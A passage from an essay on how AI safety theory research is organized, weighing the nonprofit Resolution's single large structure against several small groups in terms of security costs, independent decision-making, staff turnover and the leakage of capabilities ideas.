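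Irving thinks that many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits, where there are fewer people like them and each would make more difference, though he says it would probably be bad if they all left. He is hiring, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his argument is stronger for theorists than for people who test new models, because a theorist gives up little by leaving and becomes less likely to help colleagues build more powerful systems in casual conversation.

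### One large institution or many small ones

Resolution argues that putting many kinds of theory in one organization has advantages. One is that more researchers share the cost of security. If protecting a company's model costs $6 million a year regardless of the group's size, an organization with 60 researchers pays $100,000 per researcher. Six separate groups of ten would each pay the full amount, or $600,000 per researcher. A large organization can also share expert reviewers, and people in one area may notice an obstacle that those in another have missed.

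The main disadvantage is that fewer people make independent decisions. Resolution tries to limit this with a federated structure. A handful of research directors choose their own subjects, hire their own staff and set the culture of their teams, which should keep their research varied. But the directors all report to Irving, and they share a funder and a reputation. The withdrawn job offer suggests that concern for that reputation can override a team's interest in a researcher. If six separate nonprofits had considered him, one of them might have decided differently. Independent decisions aren't always an advantage, though, because if five of the six wanted to keep a risky theorem secret, the sixth might still publish it.

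Resolution admits that AI safety is short of researchers with enough experience to start new organizations, and that hiring them may make the shortage worse. It doesn't currently plan to train people who need a lot of guidance, although Gillen's team hopes to take interns later. To make up for this, it may give grants to smaller groups, and it promises to advocate for them with funders.

Other organizations also do theory. The Alignment Research Center and Simplex, both small theoretical groups, are growing. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a newer nonprofit whose founders come from cryptography and other fields. They hope to define AI safety precisely and then design systems that provably meet the definition, as cryptographers did for secret messages. They also plan to prove which kinds of safety are impossible. Because they learned their methods in a different field,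 they are less likely to share Resolution's blind spots than former colleagues of its staff are, and some would make good outside reviewers.

Institutions of every size have a problem when researchers change jobs. Resolution pays more than most nonprofits and universities, but it says it can't match the equity that leading AI companies give their staff. Suppose each researcher has a 10% chance of leaving for a company in any year. The chance that at least one person leaves within a year is 65% in a group of ten and over 99% in an organization of 60. If everyone in the larger organization shares ideas freely, a researcher who leaves may know the most promising results of every team. Splitting the organization into six would delay the loss only briefly, since the chance for a group of ten rises to 96% within three years.

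A researcher who leaves a nonprofit for a company may promise not to reveal anything, but can't forget which approaches worked. This makes secrecy at the nonprofit a poor long-term defense against capabilities spillovers. The move can also do a lot of good, because the researcher can explain to the company's engineers why a method is unsafe and help them replace it, something outsiders can rarely do by publishing papers.
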